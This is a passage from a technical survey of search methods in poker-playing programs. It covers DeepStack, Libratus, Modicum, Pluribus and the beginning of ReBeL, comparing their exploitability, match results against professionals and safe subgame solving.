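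LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings, and no confidence interval includes zero. The last setting targets the flop, where DeepStack depends most on its networks because it uses their estimates in place of the last two betting rounds. In this setting, LBR won at least 847 mbb/g from each competition program but lost 602 mbb/g to DeepStack.

Moravčík and colleagues also varied the list of bets that DeepStack considers for its own next action. They played 10,000 hands with each list, using the second setting in the table, where LBR had done best.

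| DeepStack's options besides fold and call | LBR's winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Pot, all-in | −479 ± 216 |
| Default list | −383 ± 219 |
| Half pot, pot, one and a half pots, two pots, all-in | −406 ± 218 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the lists. LBR could bet only the pot or all-in in this test, and all three lists contain both bets, so the test could not show whether a shorter list makes DeepStack more vulnerable to unusual bets. The 56-bet settings give better evidence on that.

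LBR never beat DeepStack, so it established no useful lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability. Like Full Cards, DeepStack may have weaknesses that LBR cannot find. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding them would require a more sophisticated opponent than LBR, which beat the earlier programs.

### The match against professionals

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries, recruited with help from the International Federation of Poker. The organizers gave each player four weeks to complete 3,000 hands and offered prizes to the top three finishers. Eleven players completed all their hands. Over all 44,852 hands played, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g, or 486 ± 40 after adjusting for luck.

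The adjustment is called AIVAT (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016). Suppose DeepStack expects to win 100 chips before the last public card, and the card raises that to 300. AIVAT subtracts the 200 chips of good luck from the result. It also corrects for the luck in DeepStack's own random choices, whose probabilities are known, but it cannot do this for the opponent's choices. It then averages the result over all the hands DeepStack might have held, since the opponent could not see which one it had.

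AIVAT uses estimates of what each situation is worth. Better estimates remove more noise, but poor ones do not bias the result. Each correction is the difference between the average estimate over all possible outcomes and the estimate for the actual outcome, so the corrections average to zero in the long run. In the original experiments, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of no-limit results by 68%, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. With DeepStack's own value estimates, AIVAT reduced it by 85%, which cuts the number of hands by a factor of about 44.

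The estimates must not depend on the results they are meant to correct. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted value estimates to the outcomes of published hands played by Pluribus, a six-player program. Depending on which estimates they used, Pluribus appeared to be either winning or losing with overwhelming statistical significance. DeepStack avoids this problem because its estimates came from its own searches, with networks trained before the match.

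The adjustment greatly changed individual results. Martin Sturc, the best of the players who finished, ended his 3,000 hands 515 mbb/g ahead in chips. After the adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of him by 70 ± 119 mbb/g, a lead that could be due to chance. It beat each of the other ten finishers by a statistically significant margin.

DeepStack ran on a single graphics card and averaged 3 seconds per action, compared with 15.4 for the humans, some of whom were playing several games at once. Its flop decisions took 5.9 seconds on average. Before the flop, it averaged 0.2 seconds because it stored the results of earlier searches and reused them when the same betting sequence came up.

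Winning by 486 mbb/g is strong evidence that DeepStack plays well, but weak evidence that it is hard to exploit. The professionals did not know DeepStack's strategy and had at most 3,000 hands to find its mistakes. Polaris had also beaten professionals, even though it was quite exploitable.

The opponents also varied in skill. Two of the eleven finishers lost about 1,000 mbb/g, significantly more than they would have lost by folding every hand. Zarick and colleagues examined the published hands and judged that many of the players' strategies were far from sound. The size of DeepStack's win therefore reflects its opponents' mistakes as well as its own strength.

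### How much of the result is due to search?

LBR won thousands of mbb/g from the competition programs and nothing from DeepStack. But those programs also grouped hands when choosing actions and translated unfamiliar bets, while DeepStack did neither, so the whole gap cannot be credited to search.

Full Cards, a precomputed strategy that distinguished every hand, helps to separate them. When LBR could only fold or call, it lost almost the same amount to Full Cards as to DeepStack. It also lost to both when it could bet the pot or go all-in, so a precomputed strategy of this kind was enough to defeat LBR in these settings. The two programs' results diverged only when LBR could use 56 bet sizes.

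This pattern suggests that search helps mainly in replying to unfamiliar bets, as far as LBR can detect. The evidence is imperfect because Full Cards used smaller stacks and LBR misses many weaknesses. LBR also lost by 336 mbb/g over 40,000 hands to a policy network that Li and colleagues trained.

DeepStack's networks estimate values but do not choose actions, so it has no strategy without at least a short search. This rules out the cleanest test of the search's effect, which would be to switch it off and keep the networks. DeepStack has no blueprint, but it still relies on precomputation because its networks are trained before play.

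Li and colleagues did, however, vary the amount of search in their version of DeepStack in matches against Slumbot. With the same networks, the program won 93 mbb/g when it used 1,000 iterations per search and lost 224 mbb/g when it used 500. Search clearly mattered for winning, but the matches did not measure how exploitability changed.

A second reconstruction did worse against Slumbot. Zarick and colleagues followed the published design closely, and their flop and turn networks had smaller errors than DeepStack's. When LBR could only fold or call, it lost to their program by 536 ± 68 mbb/g. But the program lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The ± figures are standard errors, so the loss to Slumbot is not statistically significant. Still, the program failed to beat Slumbot, a precomputed strategy whose 2016 version had lost heavily to LBR.

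Zarick and colleagues then improved the design to make Supremus. They trained its networks on 20 million turn and 5 million flop situations, and added a network for the last round, trained on 50 million more. They also gave the search more bet sizes, a faster form of CFR and more iterations. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 ± 44 mbb/g, an improvement of 239 mbb/g over the reconstruction. Because they improved both the networks and the search, the match does not show how much each contributed.

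LBR also lost more to Supremus, 951 ± 96 mbb/g when it could only fold or call. A larger loss for LBR does not imply lower exploitability, although Zarick and colleagues interpret it that way.

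## Libratus: a precomputed strategy refined late in the hand

Libratus plays the first two betting rounds mainly from a stored blueprint and searches during the last two. It doesn't need neural networks, as DeepStack does, because it starts searching late enough to reach the end of the hand. In January 2017, a few weeks after DeepStack's match, Libratus beat four professionals who specialize in heads-up no-limit hold'em.

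In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm describe three parts of Libratus: a precomputed strategy called the blueprint, a solver that worked during the hand, and a program that extended the blueprint overnight. In a shorter paper, *Libratus* (2017), they put the total computation at about 25 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

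| Use | Core-hours | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 6 million | 196 |
| Search during play | 3 million | 50 per game |
| Overnight additions | 3 million | 196 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 13 million | – |

Libratus's blueprint took less computation than Cepheus, which used 900 core-years, or nearly 8 million core-hours. Libratus's search needed far more computing power than DeepStack's, which ran on a single graphics card.

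### The blueprint

The blueprint comes from an abstraction with about 10¹² decision points, compared with 10¹⁶¹ in the full game. The abstraction distinguishes every hand in the first two rounds. In the third, it sorts 55 million combinations of private and public cards into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth, 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million. Most of its bet sizes were common in earlier top programs, but an optimization algorithm chose the sizes for the first few actions. The abstraction includes more bet sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, which reduces the error when Libratus maps an opponent's bet outside the abstraction to one inside it.

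Brown and Sandholm solved this game with a form of CFR that samples simulated hands. In each hand, one player tries every action and updates the regrets, while the other draws actions from their current strategy. The players then switch roles. Many actions are clearly bad, and exploring them every time wastes effort. In roughly the second half of the run, the program therefore explored an action whose regret R had fallen below a negative threshold C only with probability

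K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. If the regret is K below the threshold, the program explores the action half the time, and if it is 9K below, a tenth of the time. A minimum probability keeps any action from disappearing altogether.

Skipping made the computation about three times as fast. It also improved play with grouped hands, because situations that sensible play would never reach no longer affected their group's strategy.

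In the last two rounds, Libratus chooses its actions by search and uses the blueprint only to estimate what hands are worth. These estimates guide the search. Searching earlier would have taken too much computation because the search always ran to the end of the hand, as Brown, Sandholm and Amos explain in *Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* (2018). An earlier search would have been feasible only with a coarse abstraction of the rest of the hand. Brown and Sandholm thought the result would probably be no better than the blueprint, which already distinguishes every hand in the first two rounds.

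### Nested subgame solving

When the third round begins, Libratus builds a new abstraction of the rest of the hand, with many bet sizes and no grouping of hands, and solves it with CFR+. If the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction lacks, Libratus builds and solves another subgame that includes the bet. It does the same after later bets, so each subgame lies within the previous one. In practice, Libratus solves a new subgame every time the opponent bets. It also searches in the first two rounds if no further bets or raises are possible, since little of the game remains.

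Brown and Sandholm compared two versions of this method in their 2017 paper on subgame solving. The version that needs less computation starts the subgame after the unfamiliar bet and solves only what follows it. The program then adds the bet and the solution to its blueprint. The version that needs more computation starts just before the bet, adds it to the opponent's options and solves again for everything that could follow any of those options. With this version, if the first action of the hand is an unfamiliar bet, the program has to solve the whole game again.

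When an opponent makes a bet that isn't in the blueprint, the blueprint gives no range for the opponent after that bet. Unsafe solving therefore works only with the more computationally intensive version, which starts solving just before the bet. The blueprint still gives a range at that point, and the solver can work out which hands would choose the new size.

The version that needs less computation must still set a payoff for stopping in the gadget game. A fully safe payoff would be what the opponent could win against the blueprint after making the unusual bet. But the blueprint can respond to that bet only through action translation, which is too exploitable to be a useful standard. Brown and Sandholm instead estimated the most each hand could win with the bets in the blueprint's abstraction. They found that a few near-optimal bet sizes were generally enough for an accurate estimate. As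 in DeepStack, the aim is for no hand to gain from the unusual bet.

### Nested solving compared with action translation

The experiment to measure the benefit used a version of flop hold'em with bets of half, three quarters or all of the pot. The rules allow one bet before the flop and three after it. One player has a strategy for a smaller game without the three-quarter bet, while the opponent can use all three sizes. Neither player groups hands, so the two games differ only in the missing bet.

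When the opponent makes the missing three-quarter bet, the first player either translates it or solves a subgame for the rest of the hand. The subgame also leaves out later three-quarter bets, so the player solves a new subgame if the opponent makes another. The game is small enough to calculate the first player's exploitability exactly.

| Response to the missing bet | Version | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
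|---|---|---|
| Action translation | – | 1,465 |
| Resolving | Inexpensive | 150.2 |
| Reach max-margin | Expensive | 149.2 |
| Unsafe | Expensive | 148.3 |
| Max-margin | Inexpensive | 122.0 |
| Reach max-margin | Inexpensive | 119.1 |

Search reduced exploitability by 90% to 92%. The starting strategy was the same in every row, so the improvement comes from replacing translation with search. Some of the remaining exploitability may arise because the first player never makes the three-quarter bet.

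Translation led to an exploitability well above the 1,000 mbb/g that the big blind loses by folding every hand. This happened even though the translation rule was the best available and chose at random between nearby sizes, and the missing bet lay halfway between two sizes included in the player's strategy. LBR's large winnings from Full Cards had already pointed to this weakness, but they gave only a lower bound on exploitability.

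The choice of solving method mattered much less. With reach max-margin, the "expensive" version, which did more computation, was 30 mbb/g more exploitable than the "inexpensive" one. Max-margin did better than resolving, although Brown and Sandholm usually found the opposite with estimated payoffs. They attribute max-margin's usual weakness to overfitting and thought the estimates in this experiment were probably quite accurate.

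All the methods except unsafe solving used estimated payoffs, so none of the results carries a full safety guarantee, and neither does Libratus. Brown and Sandholm describe its search in their short paper as guaranteed to do no worse than the blueprint, but they acknowledge in their 2018 paper that estimates can in theory make the program more exploitable. They add in a note that Libratus used unsafe solving once in each hand, on first reaching the third round, and safe methods after that. They chose unsafe solving at that point because it often works well and needs less precomputed information.

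Libratus used nested solving only in the last two rounds. In the first two, it translated unfamiliar bets in most situations and relied on a long list of bet sizes to keep the resulting errors small. They could also affect the later search, because a translated bet makes the estimated value of reaching a subgame slightly wrong.

### The overnight additions

The third part of Libratus reduced this error during the match. Each day, it chose three bet sizes based on how often the four professionals had used them in the first round and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight. If a computation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the new size and the strategy following it to the blueprint.

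Brown and Sandholm expected opponents to find gaps in the precomputed strategy. They write that filling these gaps "fixes potential weaknesses that opponents have identified in the blueprint strategy". Filling every gap in advance would have required solving a game that was far too large, so they used the professionals' bets to decide which gaps to fill first. At three bet sizes a day, Libratus could add at most about 60 during the match, while a player with a full stack has nearly 20,000 possible bets.

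The new strategies were approximate equilibria, intended to work against any opponent who made the same bet. The process did not look for mistakes in the professionals' play. Carnegie Mellon University pointed out in an article about Libratus that a program that exploits such mistakes can become exploitable itself if the opponent changes strategy.

There was one partial exception. Libratus usually computed its response in a game where the opponent could choose between the new bet size and a standard one, but a second form of the computation left out the standard size. Brown and Sandholm call this form riskier and even exploitative, and Libratus used the result only if its opponents chose the new size most of the time.

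### How much search helped against Baby Tartanian8

Brown and Sandholm also tested Libratus with and without search against Baby Tartanian8, their own program and the winner of the 2016 competition.

| Version of Libratus | Winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely actions removed | 18 ± 21 |
| Search, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Search, as in the match against professionals | 63 ± 28 |

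*The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.*

Without search, the Libratus blueprint roughly tied with the old champion. Search raised its result by 67 mbb/g in the third row, with a margin of error of about 32 if the two tests were independent. The full version's lead of 63 mbb/g was large by the standards of the competition, where Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20 mbb/g.

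In the third row, Libratus made only bets that were in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction, so its lead did not come from bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to translate. Using its own bet sizes added only 4 mbb/g, well within the margin of error. Much of the gain probably came from distinguishing individual hands, though Libratus also searched for replies when Baby Tartanian8 made bets outside Libratus's abstraction.

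In the last two rounds, the version of Libratus in the second row removed actions to which the blueprint gave a low probability, because these were often left over from incomplete convergence. Brown and Sandholm say that this helps against opponents that don't adjust, but makes the strategy more predictable and more exploitable. The full version of Libratus used a more cautious variant in the first two rounds and did not remove these actions in the last two.

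### The match against professionals

Libratus played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou over 20 days, for a total of 120,000 hands. Each player received at least $20,000, and the four split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers paired the players and dealt each pair the same cards from opposite seats in separate rooms, as Schmid describes.

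Libratus won by 147 mbb/g. If the hands are independent, the probability of a result this strong occurring by luck is 0.0002. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard deviation of 39 for the estimate, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±76. Libratus finished ahead of all four players, but its lead over Kim, who did best of the four, was only 29 mbb/g with a standard deviation of 78, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

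DeepStack's margin of 486 mbb/g was larger, but its opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. A better comparison is with Claudico, an earlier program that lost to four professionals by more than 90 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. Schmid attributes the improvement to Libratus's use of search. But Claudico also searched late in the hand, using unsafe solving, and it had a different blueprint, so we cannot tell from the two matches how much of the improvement came from search and how much from better methods and preparation.

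The match was a more demanding test of exploitability than DeepStack's because the professionals played an average of 30,000 hands each, ten times the number that DeepStack's opponents had agreed to play. But Libratus kept changing, both through the overnight additions and by raising or lowering all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8% in each hand where it searched, which forced the players to keep adapting. Varying the sizes makes weaknesses harder for people to learn, but it offers less protection against a best response, which already includes a reply to every size.

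### An unmeasured exploitability

Nobody appears to have published an exploitability figure for the full Libratus, not even a lower bound from LBR. Brown and Sandholm report exact figures only for smaller games. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues list LBR results for DeepStack and their own program, ReBeL, but leave the entry for Libratus blank. Schmid's table of LBR results also omits Libratus. *Approximate Exploitability* calls Libratus strong, meaning hard to exploit, but bases this on the program's victory over professionals and on theoretical guarantees.

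Brown and Sandholm's guarantee for estimated payoffs covers only the subgames, not the precomputed play before them. If the blueprint makes a costly mistake before the flop, Libratus could be highly exploitable even with perfect search in the last two rounds.

LBR could test Libratus's early rounds directly with the 56-bet flop setting in which it beat the competition programs but lost to DeepStack. Libratus normally translates unfamiliar flop bets into sizes from a list, as the competition programs do, but its list is denser. The test would show whether the denser list is enough to stop LBR from winning. Any result would apply only to the version tested, because the overnight additions changed the blueprint during the match.

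## Pluribus and Modicum: limited lookahead over precomputed strategies

DeepStack can search in the early rounds because its value networks let it stop before the end of the hand. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos describe another way to stop early, which doesn't require a neural network. Where the search stops, the opponent chooses among several precomputed strategies for the rest of the hand. They used this method in Modicum, a two-player program that needs only a laptop's computing power. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, uses an extended version of the method.

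### Why one value per position fails

Brown, Sandholm and Amos show why a single value per position, which is enough in chess, fails in games with hidden information. They use a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which any win or loss involving Scissors counts double. In equilibrium, each player chooses Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%.

Suppose player 1 chooses first, in secret, and searches only one move ahead. Against an equilibrium opponent, Rock loses 1 to Paper 40% of the time and wins 2 from Scissors 20% of the time, so it averages zero, as do Paper and Scissors. If the search uses these values, every strategy looks equally good, including always playing Rock, which loses every game to an opponent who switches to Paper. The values are correct for equilibrium play, but they hold only if player 2 keeps to the same mixture whatever player 1 does.

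### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Now suppose that player 2 can choose between always Rock, always Paper and always Scissors at the point where the search stops. If player 1 chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s, player 1 wins on average

- p − 2s against always Rock;
- 2s − r against always Paper;
- 2r − 2p against always Scissors.

Player 1 can avoid losing to any of the three only if p ≥ 2s, 2s ≥ r and r ≥ p. Together these mean r = p = 2s, which is the equilibrium of 40%, 40% and 20%. Player 2 has to make the same choice in all positions that look the same to them. Otherwise, they could respond to each of player 1's secret moves as if they had seen it.

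The list of continuations must cover the ways the opponent might adapt. If the list contained only the equilibrium mixture and always playing Paper, the search could result in always playing Scissors, which loses 2 points a game to Rock.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos proved that the search finds part of an equilibrium strategy if the opponent can choose any deterministic strategy for the rest of the game. The proof assumes that the program has played an equilibrium so far and knows what each continuation is worth against equilibrium play. If the search starts partway through a hand, the program also needs the opponent's best-response values for a gadget game.

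A real program has only a blueprint and a short list of continuations. But the opponent chooses a continuation separately at each information set where the search stops, so ten continuations at 100 information sets allow 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

One way to make the list is to bias the blueprint, for example by multiplying every folding probability by ten and rescaling. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium, the biased version would do as well against it as the original does, because an equilibrium strategy mixes only actions that are equally good. The bias would help the opponent only if the searching player deviated from equilibrium in a way the biased strategy could exploit.

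The other way is to start with the blueprint as the only continuation. The program then solves the subgame, computes an approximate best response to the solution, adds that response to the list of continuations, and repeats these steps until the list is long enough.

These continuations take much less computation to evaluate than DeepStack's value networks, because the value of a fixed continuation at a given position stays the same when the ranges change during a search. According to Brown, Sandholm and Amos, preparing Modicum's values took under 1,000 core-hours, compared with more than a million for DeepStack's. However, their method needs a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, while a value network can learn values for any pair of ranges. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) treats the two methods as special cases of one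 framework.

### Exploitability as the list grows

Brown, Sandholm and Amos measured exploitability in flop hold'em, a shortened game that ends after the second betting round. The opponent opened with a bet of three quarters of the pot, but the program's blueprint contained only half-pot and pot-sized bets. The program searched to the end of the first round and estimated the values there by averaging the values for the two bets in the blueprint. After the flop, it solved the rest of the game with a safe method.

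Compared with using action translation, the program was more exploitable with one continuation and much less exploitable with more than one. With 16, it did nearly as well as if the blueprint had included the bet. The blueprint was the same throughout, so the improvement came from giving the opponent more choices. Searching to the end of the game would have done slightly better, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times larger.

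This experiment tested only one unfamiliar bet in a small game, but it shows that stopping a search early can be worse than not searching at all if the program assumes that play after that point follows a fixed strategy.

### Modicum

Modicum plays full two-player no-limit hold'em. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute, compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot and two million for Baby Tartanian8. During play, Modicum runs on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and takes an average of 20 seconds per hand.

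In the first two rounds, Modicum searches to the end of the current round, with ten continuations in the first and four in the second. From the third round on, it searches to the end of the hand. Brown, Sandholm and Amos compared three versions of the program.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one continuation | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
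| Search with several continuations | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

*Winnings in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals. Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games gives the last row as 6 ± 3 and 11 ± 5 because it reports one standard deviation.*

Search improved Modicum's result by 63 mbb/g against Baby Tartanian8 and by 22 against Slumbot. Against Baby Tartanian8, search with a single continuation accounted for 47 of the 63, and the longer list of continuations added the other 16. Against Slumbot, the longer list added 12, which is within the margin of error. The experiment does not separate the effect of the early searches from that of searches in the last two rounds, so the early ones may account for only part of the gain.

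The results probably understate Modicum's advantage, because its developers tried to avoid bets that its opponents would have had to translate. But the continuations need careful preparation. When a small neural network estimated their values at the end of the second round, Modicum lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10 mbb/g. Schmid points out that developers have to design such an evaluation by hand for each game and that its guarantees are very limited.

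Brown, Sandholm and Amos think Modicum is probably far less exploitable than the two programs it beat, but they infer this from the flop hold'em experiment and did not measure it. They report no LBR result for Modicum. The program also used unsafe solving in the first two rounds and for its first search in the third, so their equilibrium proof does not cover it.

### Pluribus

Searching to the end of the hand takes far more computation with six players, because each additional player multiplies the number of possible continuations. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which combines a coarse blueprint with limited lookahead. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and would have cost about $144 on rented machines. Libratus's blueprint took about 500 times as much computation. Pluribus plays on two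 processors with less than 128 gigabytes of memory and uses no neural networks.

Pluribus normally follows its blueprint in the first round, where the blueprint distinguishes every hand and includes many bet sizes. In the later rounds, the blueprint has only 200 hand groups per round, and Pluribus always searches. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, give the exact rules:

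- In the first round, Pluribus searches only if an opponent's raise differs by more than one big blind from every size in the blueprint and at most four players remain. It translates other unfamiliar raises. A first-round search stops at the end of the round.
- In the second round, if more than two players were still in the hand when the round began, the search stops at the end of the round or after the second raise, whichever comes first.
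- In all other cases, the search runs to the end of the hand.

Each search distinguishes every hand in the current round and sorts hands into 500 groups for each later round.

Where the search stops early, every player still in the hand chooses among four continuations, which are the blueprint and three versions of it that each multiply the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five. Pluribus itself also chooses, whereas Modicum had to follow its blueprint from that point. Brown and Sandholm found that giving the choice only to the opponent made the searching player too cautious.

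Pluribus's actions must not reveal its cards. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents could fold whenever it bet. Like DeepStack, it therefore tracks its own range and computes a strategy for every hand it might hold before acting with its actual hand.

The search is unsafe because Pluribus infers its opponents' ranges by assuming they have played the strategies it computed for them. To reduce the risk, it starts each search at the beginning of the current round, even if several players have already acted. It fixes the actions it has taken with its actual hand but lets the solver change the opponents' earlier play in that round. This allows for some departures from the assumed strategies in the current round, but not in earlier ones.

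Pluribus also plays the strategy from the solver's last iteration instead of the average strategy, which helps it avoid poor actions left over from earlier iterations. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could make Pluribus more exploitable, but they think its play is too unpredictable to exploit in practice.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats, with 10,000 hands in each. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. The copies did not adapt to their opponents and could not collude.

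| Format | Pluribus's winnings (mbb/g) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 32.7 | 14.9 |
| – against Elias | 40.2 | 21.9 |
| – against Ferguson | 25.2 | 20.2 |

These figures include the AIVAT adjustment for luck. Both overall results were significant in the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used (p = 0.028 and p = 0.014), but the margins are imprecise. The two-sided 95% intervals would be about −1 to 97 mbb/g in the first format and 3 to 62 in the second. Facebook AI, where Brown worked, reported that professionals considered the margin decisive. It would be worth about $5 a hand if each chip were a dollar.

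The professionals in the first format knew which player was Pluribus and could study how it played over the 12 days. Brown and Sandholm take the program's steady results as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. However, nobody played more than about 9,100 hands, and the earlier two-player programs show that professionals can miss large weaknesses.

The matches also don't show how much search contributed, because Pluribus never played them without it. Brown and Sandholm call limited lookahead the most important improvement in Pluribus, but say that measuring each technique's effect would have cost too much.

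### Exploitability with more than two players

Even a much longer match could not establish an exploitability for Pluribus in the usual sense, because equilibrium strategies lose their guarantee when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player chooses a place on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. The game has infinitely many equilibria, because any even spacing of the players is one. If each player independently picks an equilibrium and takes a place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

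Players who follow different equilibria can get disastrous results, as Schmid shows with the game of Chicken. Two drivers reach a crossroads, and each can stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0, a driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, each loses 100. In one equilibrium the first driver goes and the second stops, and in another they swap roles. If each driver follows the equilibrium that favours them, both go and each loses 100.

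Chicken becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions, pays the drivers' winnings and collects their losses. Going is still part of an equilibrium, and a driver who goes can still lose 100. With three players, an opponent's mistake can hurt both that opponent and a player following an equilibrium strategy, while benefiting someone else.

Measuring instead how much a player would lose if all the others cooperated against them would test resistance to collusion, which poker forbids. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beats strong human players, rather than for an equilibrium or any other theoretical standard. Pluribus's record is evidence that they succeeded, but not that the program is hard to exploit.

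### Safe search with more than two players

Li and Huang use the best-response gap, a measure that still makes sense with several players. For a set of strategies, one for each player, the gap is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. They define search as safe if it does not increase this gap.

A version of one of their examples shows how the usual gadget game can fail to ensure this. Player A can do nothing or make a move that takes 1 from B and gives it to C, unless B dodges. Under the blueprint, A does nothing and B doesn't dodge. If search leads A to make the move, A still breaks even, but B loses 1 that it could have kept by dodging, so the gap rises from 0 to 1. The safety check for B doesn't detect this, because B's best response is still worth 0. Only C's value is higher than it was under the blueprint.

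Li and Huang's theorem therefore adds up the effects on all the opponents. It states that

new gap ≤ old gap + A + M + ε + Θ,

where

- A is what the searching player could have gained in the subgame by playing a best response to the blueprint's opponents;
- M is the total amount by which the opponents' best responses in the subgame exceed the values the blueprint promised them, weighted by how likely the others' play and the cards are to lead there;
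- ε is the part of A that the new strategy fails to collect;
- Θ limits how much the players' total winnings can change, and is zero in poker if the house takes no share of the pot.

The term A matters even with two players, because a larger gap does not always mean that the searching player has become easier to beat. Suppose an opponent can either take 1 from the searching player at once or enter a subgame where the blueprint lets both break even. In the blueprint, the opponent mistakenly enters the subgame. If search finds a way for the searching player to win 1 there, the opponent's possible gain from changing strategy rises from 1 to 2, and so the gap grows. But the searching player is no more exploitable, because the most they can lose is still 1.

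Li and Huang used the theorem's limit on how much the gap can increase to check each search in three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, with blueprints of varying quality. They called a change harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and accepted a change only if the computed limit was at most 0.02 antes.

| Game | Search method | Harmful changes | Changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
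| Kuhn | Standard gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Gadget with ranges for all players | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc | Standard gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Gadget with ranges for all players | 2% | 87% |

The check rejected every harmful change, along with many harmless ones, especially in Kuhn poker. The gadget with ranges for all players weights hands as Pluribus does, but Pluribus does not use a gadget, so these rates don't apply to it directly.

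In six-player Kuhn poker, both gadgets produced harmful changes 36% of the time, and the check again rejected all of them. The check took about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for a typical gadget search.

This safety is relative to the blueprint. If the blueprint has a large gap, the new strategies may have one too, and even a small gap does not limit what a player could lose if several opponents changed their play. The theorem also covers only changes to one player's strategy in subgames that run to the end of the game. Li and Huang leave open how to extend it to searches that stop early, as Pluribus's often do in the first two rounds. The continuations in such a search may not include an opponent's best response, so the check could underestimate the harm.

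## ReBeL: training with the same search that is used in play

ReBeL, a program from Facebook's AI laboratory, starts with an untrained value network and plays against itself, searching at every decision. The search results train the network, and the better network improves later searches. ReBeL doesn't need the reasonable blueprint that Pluribus and Modicum must have before their searches can work, or value networks trained on millions of randomly generated situations, as DeepStack does. The Go and chess program AlphaZero had already learned in a similar way, but its method fails when players have hidden cards.

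*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* compares training on DeepStack's data to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Most such positions would never come up in a game, so training a network on them is wasted effort.

### Poker with a referee

Imagine a card game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise on each turn. Suppose that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with each of the 52 cards. The referee then picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the player's actual card, and carries it out.

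Both players hear every announcement, so both can update both ranges by Bayes' rule. If a player announces that they would raise with any ace and with nothing else, everyone, including that player, learns from a raise that the card is an ace. Neither player knows anything that the other doesn't, so the game has become one of perfect information, like chess, although its positions and moves are much more complicated. A position consists of the public information and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player may hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card.

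Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues call such a position a public belief state. In hold'em, it contains the public cards, the bets and 1,326 probabilities for each player. They argue that the game with the referee is strategically identical to the original if the players know each other's strategies, because each player could then work out the referee's announcements.

A public belief state has a single value, unlike an ordinary position in a game with hidden information. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors variant where results involving Scissors count double, player 1 secretly chooses first. If player 1 always plays Rock, the resulting public belief state is worth −1 to player 1, because player 2's best reply is Paper. If player 1 plays the equilibrium mixture of 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, the state is worth 0. A search that looks one move ahead can therefore tell the two strategies apart by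 evaluating the public belief states they lead to.

ReBeL runs CFR on the ordinary game because an announcement involves too many probabilities to try the possibilities one by one, as a chess program tries moves. CFR requires a value for each hand, and Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that these hand values describe how the value of the whole public belief state changes as the range shifts.

The value of a public belief state is unique, but the values of the hands in it need not be, as a coin game shows. Player 1 sees a coin that landed Heads with probability β. Player 2 guesses how it landed, winning 1 from player 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Player 2 guesses the likelier side, so the state is worth −|2β − 1| to player 1. At β = 0.6, player 2 guesses Heads, which makes Heads worth −1 to player 1 and Tails worth 1, for an average of −0.2. At β = 0.5, every way of guessing is equally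 good for player 2, so the average is 0 but the values of Heads and Tails depend on how player 2 guesses.

### The training loop

ReBeL plays each training hand as follows:

1. It builds a subgame from the current public belief state to the end of the betting round.
2. It runs CFR on the subgame. On each iteration, the value network estimates what each hand is worth at the edge of the subgame, given the players' current ranges.
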